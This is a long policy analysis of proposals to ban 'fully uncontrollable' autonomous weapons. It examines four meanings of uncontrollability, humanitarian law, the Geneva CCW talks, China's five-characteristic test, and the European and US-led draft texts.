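# A commitment not to develop or use fully uncontrollable weapons systems: what it would require and whether it can be defined

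## What it would mean to give up uncontrollable weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone is not one, because the pilot picks the target. States have held formal talks in Geneva since 2014 on these weapons, under the name lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and still disagree about which of them, if any, to give up. A ban on the entire category would cover the naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own, which many fleets have carried for decades, so most proposals are narrower.

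Control is one possible basis for the narrower line. A government would promise not to develop or use weapons whose operation people cannot control or supervise, but could still build autonomous weapons that people can. The idea appeals to governments that agree on little else in this field, since hardly any general wants a weapon that people cannot control. But a promise to give up only what signatories do not want may forbid nothing. Whether this one forbids anything depends on what "cannot control" means.

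### The parts of the promise

The exact phrase "fully uncontrollable weapons systems" appears to have no single author, and similar phrases do not all cover the same weapons. The closest is in the Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024), a campaigning document, which says that autonomous weapons respond to stimuli from their surroundings, making their behaviour "uncontrollable and unpredictable". Read literally, that covers every autonomous weapon. According to A News, the coalition Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, along with any that target people.

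UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose a narrower class in the United Nations report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) summarises his proposal as a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict. If a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned, the treaty would not ban a weapon without oversight that an army could still use lawfully. In August 2026 Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for a ban on weapons that target humans and on "unpredictable" ones. The Los Angeles Times article *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026) describes unpredictable weapons as those whose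 outcome a human operator cannot predict after deployment.

The proposals also differ in which acts they rule out. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2018), a network of scholars, wanted states to begin by declaring that they would forgo the development, testing, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, partly to gain time before an arms race. Human Rights Watch would have a treaty ban development, production and use. A promise about use alone is much weaker because it lets a state build the weapon, store it, and decide in the middle of a war whether to keep the promise. A promise about development removes that option, but it also affects laboratory research on guidance software that may serve weapons people control closely.

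One government could make the promise, or a group of like-minded governments, every party to a treaty, or a pair of rivals. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, proposed a version for rivals in his response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The United States and China would each pledge that a person must authorise any use of a weapon in peacetime encounters, such as when one side's fighters intercept the other's aircraft. Exchanging pledges gives each side a reason to keep its word as long as the other does, whereas a pledge by one government alone does not restrain its enemies.

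### Four meanings of "uncontrollable"

People call weapons "uncontrollable" in at least four senses. It may be impossible to stop the weapon after launch, to see what it is doing in time to judge it, to predict with reasonable confidence what it will attack, or to limit its effects to the target. A weapon can have any one of these faults without the others.

If the inability to stop a weapon once it is fired were enough to make it uncontrollable, the commitment would rule out ordinary artillery. Nobody can call back a shell fired at a tank in an empty field, but the crew can use firing tables to predict roughly where it will land, a spotter can watch it fall, and the blast is confined to that area.

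A hypothetical drone can receive a coded recall signal but transmits nothing, to avoid revealing its position. It attacks only one model of military radar, over a desert where the only radar belongs to an air-defence battery. Its crew can predict what it will strike and can stop it at any moment, but they cannot see whether they should, so the drone fails on supervision.

If a small armed drone uses image-recognition software to pick one vehicle out of a mixed column, nobody can predict before take-off whether it will pick a tank or a tractor. An operator who watches the live video and has an abort switch can still supervise and stop the drone, provided it waits some seconds before it strikes, and its charge is too small to harm much beyond the vehicle.

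The clearest case of uncontrollable effects is a remotely piloted aircraft carrying a contagious disease agent. The pilot can see the ground and turn back until the canister opens. After that, nobody can control the disease, even though the pilot knows fairly well that it will spread to people nobody targeted.

The scope of the promise therefore depends on what "fully" means. If any one of the four faults makes a weapon fully uncontrollable, the promise forbids shells. If a weapon must have all four, a machine that nobody can supervise or predict is exempt as long as it has a small warhead or a working off-switch, and the promise may forbid no weapons at all. China's definition is similarly demanding, as it requires five characteristics to be present together. A definition between these extremes would have to specify which faults count and how severe they must be.

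Weapons can be hard to classify by how controllable they are, even when investigators have the wreckage. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) reports that investigators found a commercial Nvidia computer on board and concluded that onboard AI had guided the drone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the drone had no antenna for human piloting and carried pretrained target categories. On that evidence, nobody could have steered it after launch, and probably nobody could have watched or recalled it either.

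The two accounts differ on a detail that determines whether it was unpredictable. The Los Angeles Times reports that people programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, while an opinion piece in Help Net Security says they sent it only towards the area. In the newspaper's version, the crew knew quite well what the drone would hit, and the software selected the exact object. Four months later, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, drawing on the German agency DPA, still cited experts who saw no evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons in war (*Гутериш настоя за ограничения върху оръжията, способни да убиват без човешка намеса*). The disagreement is probably partly about facts, and seems to be partly about what "fully" means.

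### Where people can exercise control

Before launch, people control the weapon through testing and settings. Engineers test how it behaves, and a commander then decides what kinds of object it may attack, in what area and for how long. The commander normally does not choose the individual target. The presentation *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) describes the weapon as striking on the basis of a generalised "target profile", such as a certain shape or heat signature, so the user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place.

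During operation, a person may approve each strike or only watch. As a last resort, someone can call the weapon off if there is time and a signal can reach it. Military writers say a human is *in* the loop if the weapon waits for approval before each attack, *on* the loop if it attacks unless someone stops it, and *out of* the loop if it attacks without approval and no one can stop it.

A system can be labelled as having a human in or on the loop even if that person has little control over it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, another respondent to Sisson, wants a human in or on the loop whenever a system identifies targets for lethal attack, but he warns that in many systems with those labels the human role is often "reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight". An operator who has two seconds for each of thirty alerts and approves every one is only nominally in the loop. Judging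 whether an operator has control requires knowing what they can see, how long they have to decide, and whether they ever refuse.

A harder difficulty is that armies want these weapons partly because they can in theory operate without a constant communication link, in places where the signal between user and weapon is lost, as Blanchard explains in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. In those places the weapon is designed to work without supervision or a way to abort, so the only control left is what people settled before launch. A promise that demands control during operation would therefore take away one of the main reasons for buying the weapon, but one that accepts control before launch as sufficient would arguably have permitted the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, since someone had programmed where it went.

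### A property of the weapon, or of how an army uses it

Some definitions treat controllability as a property of the machine. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) does not count "automatic" systems as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) because, it says, their action follows a programmed process and is totally predictable. On this view, one could in principle classify a weapon by inspecting it, without seeing it in use.

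*Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, attributes control mostly to the circumstances in which a weapon is used. Users of existing defensive systems know roughly where force will fall, and they are present to notice changes and switch the system off. The targets are also simple, such as projectiles in the sky. If the same system were left running unattended beside a civilian airport, its user would lose most of that control.

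PAX's view fits the known cases better, but it complicates a commitment not to "develop or use" such weapons. A commitment on use can rule out particular circumstances, such as operating in a town, for more than an hour, or out of radio contact. Because nobody has yet deployed the prototype, a commitment on development has to refer to something about the machine itself, such as the lack of any means to switch it off, or rely on a forecast of how armies will use it.

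The two-tier approach, which a growing number of states support, offers a partial way around this. Blanchard and Goussac describe its upper tier as the types *and* uses of autonomous weapons that would be unlawful in all circumstances. The lower tier sets limits and requirements for the rest. A weapon that is controllable only under certain conditions goes in the lower tier, with those conditions attached.

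### The law that already applies

Humanitarian law applies to armies whatever weapons they use, including autonomous ones. Under the rule of distinction, they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The duty of precautions requires those who plan an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

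Each of these rules requires predicting what a weapon will do. A commander who cannot tell what a weapon will hit cannot weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage, which is why unpredictability troubles lawyers more than the inability to recall a weapon does. A News reports that the ICRC has warned that difficulties in predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons make compliance harder.

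Treaty law already covers one of the four senses of "uncontrollable". Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. An attack with the contagious agent on the aircraft would be indiscriminate under any definition of autonomy. An attack with a sufficiently erratic drone might be too, because nobody could direct it. No comparable rule prohibits a weapon merely because people cannot recall or supervise it, and the duty to suspend an attack does not plainly require an army to keep a radio link open. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Blanchard and Goussac note that the ICRC regards the ban on indiscriminate attacks as customary law, which binds states whether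 or not they have joined the treaty.

Article 36 of the same Protocol requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own legal review and has no duty to publish the result. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers face the problem that PAX's examples raise, because they must judge the machine together with how the army intends to use it.

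### The Geneva talks and the forms a promise can take

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty adopted in 1980 that has 128 parties. Blanchard and Goussac describe it as using separate protocols to apply two general rules to particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The rules prohibit indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The protocols mainly govern use, so a ban on development would go further than the CCW usually has.

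In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, open to all of them. Since 2023 its mandate has been to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The chair's successive drafts are called the rolling text. In November 2026 the parties gave the group two more years without settling the instrument's legal form.

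The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block a measure that all the others support. This protects the military powers and keeps them in the negotiations. Human Rights Watch points to other treaty processes that decided by vote, which prevented powerful states from blocking the results. A treaty negotiated this way can be stricter, but the states that would have blocked it can refuse to join.

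A government that does not want to wait can make its own pledge. ActuIA reported that France has confirmed it will not develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons systems. Its Defence Ethics Committee, a standing body that advises the armed forces ministry, backed the decision in its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems*. *French Defense Ethics Committee's Opinion* lists among the reasons that such weapons would break the chain of command and offer no assurance of compliance with humanitarian law. A unilateral pledge can be legally binding if the government intends it to be. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests. More often, such a pledge is policy, and ministers can reword it.

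Britain's earlier position was that it "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". Later a defence minister told parliament that the country does not use systems that employ lethal force without "context appropriate human involvement". UNA-UK, the United Nations Association in Britain, found the newer statement less reassuring, with reason, because it describes present practice and no longer mentions development. The new policy also brought a gain, the government's recognition that systems without such involvement would be unacceptable. The organisation Article 36 welcomed this in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* but complained that the policy lacked detail.

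The United States governs autonomous weapons through an internal order, Directive 3000.09. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as requiring designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with senior review of certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive therefore requires review of their development but does not renounce it.

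In February 2023 the United States announced the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a statement that governments can endorse without taking on legal obligations. Its guidelines include legal reviews and oversight by senior officials (Inside Unmanned Systems, *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*). Michael Klare objected that a state could endorse the principles and then violate them with impunity (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Plan for “Responsible Military Use of AI” Constructive but Inadequate*). Stop Killer Robots (2023) ranked the commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed.

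Diplomats whom Blanchard and Goussac interviewed thought declarations could shape expectations and prepare the ground for binding rules, but saw a risk that governments would treat them as the final step. Declarations are also easy to agree on because governments don't have to define the terms. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds that there are still no agreed definitions or guidelines for how AI might feature in nuclear operations.

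A protocol to the CCW would be a treaty, binding on the states that accept it. States could also write a separate treaty elsewhere. Under either one, the parties could accuse one another of breach, so each would want to know beforehand which of its own weapons the text covers. That would make it much harder to leave the definition vague. Within the CCW, the consensus rule also gives every participating military power a veto over the definition.

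## China's test of five characteristics that must all be present

Unlike the United States and Russia, China has said for years that it would support a treaty banning some autonomous weapons. Its three-page submission to the expert group, *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable systems, which states would prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. Several European governments favour the same two-tier structure but base the distinction on responsible command and compliance with the law. China bases it on a list of five characteristics, and a weapon would apparently need all five to be banned.

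### The five characteristics

China defines lethality as a "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means". An unarmed scout drone therefore falls outside the banned class even if it flies its whole mission autonomously. China argues that autonomy raises humanitarian concerns only when it forms part of the killing chain, the steps that lead from observing a target to attacking it.

By autonomy, China means that nobody intervenes in or controls the weapon "during the entire process of executing a task". A weapon does not meet this condition if an operator intervenes even once, for example to confirm the target halfway through the flight. China does not specify when a task begins. If it begins when an officer chooses the area and the kind of target, somebody has always intervened and no weapon could qualify, so the condition makes sense only if the task begins at launch.

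Termination must also be impossible, meaning that nobody can end the operation once it has started. Read literally, this criterion would exclude from the ban a common type of weapon, one with an off-switch that stops working when the enemy jams its radio link, because a switch that works some of the time is still a way to terminate the operation.

China defines indiscriminate killing as a device killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". That describes a machine that makes no distinctions at all. It does not obviously cover a more likely problem, which is software that tries to tell soldiers from civilians and often gets it wrong.

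Evolution means that the device learns by interacting with its environment and expands its capabilities beyond what people expected. Elsa Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, takes this to mean online learning, in which a machine keeps changing its behaviour while it operates. If engineers trained the software and froze it before launch, the weapon does not evolve in this sense, however badly it misjudges a scene unlike any in its training.

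The list goes back to a position paper that China submitted in April 2018, which *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) quotes at length. In 2018 the five characteristics defined LAWS, so a weapon that lacked any one of them fell outside the subject of the talks. In 2022 China used almost the same wording to define only the unacceptable systems and left the definition of LAWS open. A weapon that lacks one of the characteristics can therefore now be considered for regulation.

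### How each condition shrinks the class

China's test bans a weapon only if it has all five characteristics, so adding a characteristic can narrow the banned class but never widen it. A drone that hunts people without help, fires at everyone it finds and keeps learning new ways to do so would fall outside the class if it had a working off-switch. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, noted that under the original list, a failsafe that shuts the system down after a malfunction is enough to exclude it, as is even limited human involvement. A manufacturer could exempt almost any design by fitting an off-switch, even if no crew ever used it.

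The other conditions have the same effect. An ordinary anti-personnel mine kills, operates without human involvement once laid, usually cannot be switched off, and explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. It falls outside China's definition only because it does not learn.

China's two categories also leave a gap between them. China describes acceptable systems as always under human control, compliant with humanitarian law, and able to be suspended by people at any time. A homing missile that nobody can call back does not fit that description, but it is not unacceptable either, because it goes after a particular target. If each of the other four characteristics is either present or absent, there are sixteen possible kinds of lethal weapon. The ban covers one, and at most two could be acceptable, because the description of acceptable systems leaves only evolution open. At least thirteen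 are in neither category, although some may be impossible to build.

Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), assumes that China would allow everything in the gap as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement. That is a plausible guess about Chinese policy, but China's description of acceptable systems is stricter.

### Whether all five are really necessary

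China writes in the working paper that the basic characteristics of unacceptable systems "should include but not limited to" the five, which complicates this reading. If all five are required, the phrase would let negotiators add a sixth requirement, and the ban would cover even less. But the five could instead be examples, in which case a weapon with some other serious fault might also be unacceptable and the ban could cover more.

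In the following paragraph China writes that systems with "all of the five characteristics" clearly carry significant humanitarian risks, and that states could work towards a legal instrument to prohibit "such weapons systems". Read strictly, this makes the five characteristics together sufficient for a ban, but China never writes that a weapon with only four would be exempt. A diplomat who wanted a wider prohibition could fairly cite this text to the Chinese delegation.

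There is little reason to expect much from that. China proposes to prohibit only weapons with all five characteristics, and Mako finds that it kept to this requirement through the expert group's 2025 sessions. The English text is also a weak basis for close reading, since the version China (2022) first circulated in July is labelled "Unofficial Translation" and the United Nations text of August repeats its wording. The requirement that all five be present is the better guide to what China would sign, though the looser phrase leaves it room to accept more later.

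### The case for a narrow test

Kania criticises the test by remarking that no military appears interested in weapons that people could never terminate, but this is also the best argument for it. The CCW decides by consensus, and weapons that no military wants are among the few that all states might agree to give up. A ban is easiest to agree on before any army depends on the weapon. China's model is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which Bode and colleagues describe as a pre-emptive ban.

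*China's position on autonomous weapons*, which draws on interviews with members of the Chinese delegation, reports that they do not consider the definition narrow. They think rapid technical progress could soon make weapons with zero human oversight a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. If they are right, a treaty would prevent weapons that might otherwise be developed.

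The test also excludes existing defences such as naval guns that shoot down missiles, because their crews can turn them off and they do not fire regardless of target. China argues that autonomy at some steps of the killing chain need not have indiscriminate effects, and that general prohibitions could weaken states' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully. A government could join China's ban without first checking whether its own ships complied, which is an advantage over definitions that depend on how much control is enough.

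### A ban on what is already illegal

One of the five conditions is indiscriminate killing, and as Kania points out, a weapon with that characteristic would inherently violate the rule of distinction. Using it would almost always be unlawful already, and the other four conditions can only narrow the class of weapons further. So if China's treaty covered use alone, it would forbid almost nothing new. To change much, it would also have to cover development, which humanitarian law regulates less than use.

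On 13 April 2018 China's delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Kania, citing the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reports that the delegation stressed that the ban was "limited to use only". On the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous swarms of drones. The contest was compatible with the proposal, which would have let the air force build such weapons. China's position paper, issued a few days earlier, had not called for a treaty, although China had supported a binding protocol in December 2016.

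China has since mentioned development too. Bode and colleagues cite a 2021 foreign ministry statement in favour of states agreeing not to *develop* weapons that choose and attack targets entirely on their own, with no possibility of "human suspension at any time". That ban would be far wider than the one in the 2022 working paper, because it would cover any fully autonomous weapon that people could not suspend. The 2022 paper refers to prohibiting the weapons it describes but does not list which acts the ban would cover.

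In May 2026 Meng Xiangqing, who led the Chinese delegation at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, said that China opposes both developing and using lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control (Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*). This is the clearest recent statement that China's objection extends to development. But he was answering questions at a conference, and the newspaper does not report what he meant by human control, so his remark should not be treated as replacing the five-part test.

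China has an answer to the complaint that its ban duplicates existing law. According to Bode and colleagues, it considers that law not robust enough and disputes that Article 36 legal reviews are sufficient. This is a reasonable argument for a treaty, but it is weaker when the treaty's definition includes a breach of existing law as one of five conditions.

### China's own weapons

Critics also object that the test would not cover any weapon China is building. Bode and colleagues list three Chinese loitering munitions, the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, which can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. (A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack.) A weapon that identifies targets is not indiscriminate in China's sense, so these munitions would be exempt even if nobody supervised them. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary,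 warned that Chinese companies were selling drones to the Middle East that they advertised as capable of full autonomy, including targeted strikes. These drones would be exempt for the same reason.

The Chinese military defines an "AI weapon" much more broadly than China's diplomats define the weapons covered by their test. Its official 2011 dictionary describes an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The entry does not require the weapon to be unstoppable or to learn in the field, and a weapon that distinguishes enemy targets could hardly meet the diplomats' condition of indiscriminate killing.

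Analysts disagree about China's motives. Kania connects the definition with "legal warfare", the Chinese military's practice of using law to constrain opponents while avoiding constraint itself, and suggests that China may want to pressure democracies, where public opinion has more influence. Bode and colleagues emphasise China's fear of the United States. Chinese officials have warned that technologically advanced states could exploit autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony", and a ban might restrain such states.

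There is some evidence that China's interest in control is sincere. Kania also argues that the Chinese military is unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, because its command culture prizes centralised control and it is reluctant to give even its human officers much freedom. This makes China's promise more believable, but also less of a concession, since the military would be giving up something it did not want. China is also not unusual in sparing its own programmes. Mako compares its secrecy about legal reviews with that of other major powers, which also disclose little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

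### The trouble with "evolution"

Evolution is the hardest of the five characteristics to apply. China refers to capabilities that exceed "human expectations" without specifying whose. An engineer who has watched a system misbehave in a hundred trials will expect behavior that would surprise the officer using it. Developers could keep a weapon outside the definition by predicting in writing that it might do almost anything, because little it did would then exceed their expectations. A reviewer examining a prototype before deployment has to decide whether it will surprise people later, which is difficult to establish by testing.

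China partly concedes this in the working paper. It encourages "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution" because the technology is still developing, but proposes none.

The idea behind the word is still serious. On 31 August 2026 INHR, an organisation that runs dialogues between experts from countries with AI weapons, told the expert group that control depends partly on whether a person can understand and direct a system whose behaviour may change over time (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript). It proposed setting mission boundaries and giving people ways to slow, pause or stop the system. INHR's approach treats changing behaviour as a reason for more control over any weapon that has it. China's test makes it another condition that must be met before a ban applies, so a weapon that nobody can stop and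 that kills everyone it encounters would stay legal under the proposed treaty if it never learns.

### China's position in the 2026 talks

At the same meeting the experts were finishing their characterisation, which describes the systems their text covers. The Chinese delegate warned that too narrow a scope would leave loopholes and too wide a scope would hold back future technology. Most of his amendments would have narrowed the scope. He asked the group to delete a sentence under which a system remains covered even when a person has designed or programmed its set of potential targets. He called the sentence vague and said it might cover missiles. Pakistan's delegate had earlier described it as "the heart of the paragraph", because the group was most worried about weapons that are given a broad target profile and then select their own targets within it.

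China also wanted the text to specify that LAWS are "designed to be used to kill people" and capable of doing so. In 2022 it had defined lethality by payload and means, so the new wording would have added the designer's purpose. The text might then not cover a munition built to destroy tanks or radars, even though it would kill the crew. Switzerland objected that "designed to" shifts attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. The United States, Russia and India also asked for the description to include lethality in some form.

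The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, and the parties met the following week to prepare for their November conference. At that meeting, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, while Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. China welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), but did not mention a binding treaty.

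China says it will support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". Mako reports that in October 2025 China said this required prior consensus on a working characterisation and on the scope of regulation. The September report contained an agreed characterisation, so part of the condition had arguably been met. But China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted in October 2026 on a resolution calling for negotiations, as it had the year before. The vote was 163 in favour and five against, with nine abstentions. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity" (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*).

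The ambiguity lasted through the November conference. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) names the United States, Israel and Russia, but not China, among the arms-producing countries that opposed binding rules. The outcome fit China's September request fairly well. Under its new two-year mandate, the expert group will recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)), so China can wait until 2028 to say whether it thinks the conditions are mature.

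## Definitions by responsible command and by law

In the summer of 2022, while China was circulating its list of five characteristics, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden issued a *Working paper* (2022) proposing a ban based on who is responsible for the weapon. The following March, the United States and five allies submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), whose main test is whether an army could ever use the weapon lawfully. Neither group listed technical features that would make a weapon unacceptable.

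The Europeans were looking for wording that could win consensus, which was hard to reach. In 2021 the expert group had failed to adopt a substantive report, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) attributes much of that failure to opposition from Russia, India and Cuba.

### What the European paper would outlaw

The seven states wanted every party to the CCW to commit "not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use" a certain kind of fully autonomous lethal weapon, namely those "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". The sponsors did not specify whether the commitment would be a treaty or a political promise. (The expert group's own *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists Italy as an eighth sponsor, though the paper itself does not.)

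A chain of command is responsible when officers answer to their superiors for what their subordinates do. Additional Protocol I includes this requirement in its definition of armed forces, which must be under a command responsible to the state for the conduct of its subordinates.

In the proposed preamble, governments would recognise that weapons nobody can use in accordance with international law are "de facto prohibited", and that weapons completely outside human control and responsible command are "therefore" unlawful. The second claim depends on the premise that nobody can use a weapon lawfully unless people control it and commanders answer for it, which the paper doesn't state. The expert group more or less supplied this premise in 2019, when it agreed that humanitarian law imposes duties on states and people, not machines, and that operators and commanders must apply the rules on attacks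 through a chain of responsible command and control. If a weapon has no commander, nobody can carry out those duties.

### What "completely outside" leaves out

The word "completely" makes the banned class very small. Suppose an officer chooses a valley and a type of vehicle to target, launches a drone and then loses contact with it. The drone selects and attacks its target on its own, but it is not completely outside human control, because the officer decided where it would search and what it would search for. A working off-switch would also keep a weapon out of the class, as it does under China's test.

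Some governments had previously defined the whole subject this narrowly. Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021) quotes a French paper arguing that remotely operated and supervised weapons should not count as LAWS. Britain defined LAWS so narrowly that it believed they "do not, and may never, exist". A weapon completely outside human control would presumably have to start a mission that nobody ordered or replace its assigned targets with its own, and no army has much reason to want such a weapon.

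Other governments proposed a wider ban in the same year. Anand and Puscas (2023) compared the texts for the UN's disarmament research institute in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and found that a group of 23 states, including Austria, Mexico and New Zealand, considered a weapon unlawful if it would select and engage targets without any human control. That wording concerns selecting and engaging targets, whereas the seven European states refer to the weapon's operation as a whole. In a 2021 forerunner of the European paper, France and Germany had accepted that machines could perform some of the calculations between identifying a target and engaging it.

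The word "and" is also ambiguous. If an officer orders the launch of a drone that nobody can steer, stop or predict, the drone is outside human control but inside a chain of command. If a weapon has to be outside both, the ban does not cover this drone. The sponsors used the same phrase in both the preamble and the commitment without explaining it.

Besides its ban, the European paper sets conditions for all other lethal weapons with autonomous features. Governments would commit to develop or use these weapons only when the conditions are met, so a weapon that failed one would be forbidden too. People must have "sufficient assurance" at all times that the weapon, once activated, will act in a foreseeable way. During development, engineers must test its reliability and lawyers must review it. Commanders must set the types of target and limits on area and time, and a person must approve any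 substantial change to the mission.

This also avoids the gap in China's scheme. The European paper's conditions cover a homing missile that nobody can call back, and a government may use such a missile if it meets them.

The sponsors wanted communication links and the ability to deactivate the weapon, "unless technically not feasible". This exception is large because it does not distinguish between a weapon that could never have had an off-switch and one whose maker chose to leave it out. A manufacturer that omitted the radio receiver to save weight could claim that deactivating that model is not feasible.

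France later supported a much wider description of the weapons under discussion. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, part of a civil-society record of the talks, quotes the French delegation in September 2025 as wanting the characterisation to "remain wide reaching". Several delegations pointed out that describing a system in the text does not prohibit it, because the prohibitions are in a separate part.

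### The draft articles, clause by clause

Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States sponsored the March 2023 version of the draft articles. By the time the articles returned in 2025, Poland, Czechia and the three Baltic states had joined, bringing the number of sponsors to eleven (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2025). The UN disarmament office lists no new version among the 2026 papers (UNODA, 2026).

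Article 1 begins with weapons that humanitarian law already forbids anyone to use: those of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, those that are inherently indiscriminate, and those that are otherwise incapable of lawful use. To prevent governments from developing autonomous weapons of this kind, it then provides that nobody may design one to:

- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among the civilian population;
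- conduct attacks that would "invariably" cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage;
- conduct attacks that would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators using it.

The ban on targeting civilians depends on what the designer intended. It covers a drone programmed to hunt refugees, but not one that is designed to target soldiers and repeatedly misidentifies farmers as soldiers.

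The word "invariably" limits the clause on excessive harm in a similar way. The clause would not cover a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten, so it would not stop anyone from designing one. An army that used such a weapon would probably break the existing rule on proportionality repeatedly.

The clause on responsibility is the closest counterpart to the European test, but it is hard to think of a weapon it forbids. The United States told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that using an autonomous weapon provides no basis for excluding legal responsibility. If people always remain responsible for the weapons they use, they are responsible for any attack they carry out with one, whatever its design. The clause might still forbid a machine that launches itself without orders, although the sponsors give no example.

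A further paragraph of Article 1 sets a broader limit than these three bans. It allows governments to develop autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control the weapons' effects in attacks, to the degree that distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of use. This partly covers two of the four meanings of "uncontrollable", because it rules out some weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict and some whose effects they cannot limit. It does not require that anyone be able to stop or watch the weapon.

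To this end, the sponsors say developers should take measures including rigorous testing, legal reviews, and limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of the weapon's operation. Developers should also consider self-destruct mechanisms and ways to reduce automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine's recommendations too readily.

Article 1 covers weapons that "cannot, under any circumstances" comply with the law, a phrase as restrictive as "completely" in the European paper. For example, an erratic drone that attacks any large metal object it detects would be a disaster over a town, but a commander could lawfully use it against an enemy fleet in mid-ocean with no civilian ship within its range. Since almost any weapon could be used somewhere that it would harm only soldiers, very few are unlawful by their nature. The requirement to anticipate and control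 a weapon's effects is more useful here because it refers to the circumstances in which the army expects to use the weapon.

The remaining articles regulate use. Commanders must intend to strike military objectives, but these can be "potential" targets, so a commander does not need to know which tank the weapon will find. The weapon must be reliable enough in the circumstances to direct force at such targets. Whether a soldier may lawfully rely on an autonomous function can depend on its expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. A crew might therefore be justified in switching a gun to automatic during a sudden missile attack, but not an hour later when they have time to aim it themselves.

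### Why avoid technical features

The case against classifying weapons by their technology dates from the first meeting of the expert group. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the United States argued that new developments would soon make definitions based on levels of autonomy or types of machine reasoning obsolete. It compared the software to a rocket engine. The law of war applies to how people use the rocket in combat, whether its fuel is solid or liquid. Likewise, it argued, lawyers should consider how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do, whatever algorithm it runs.

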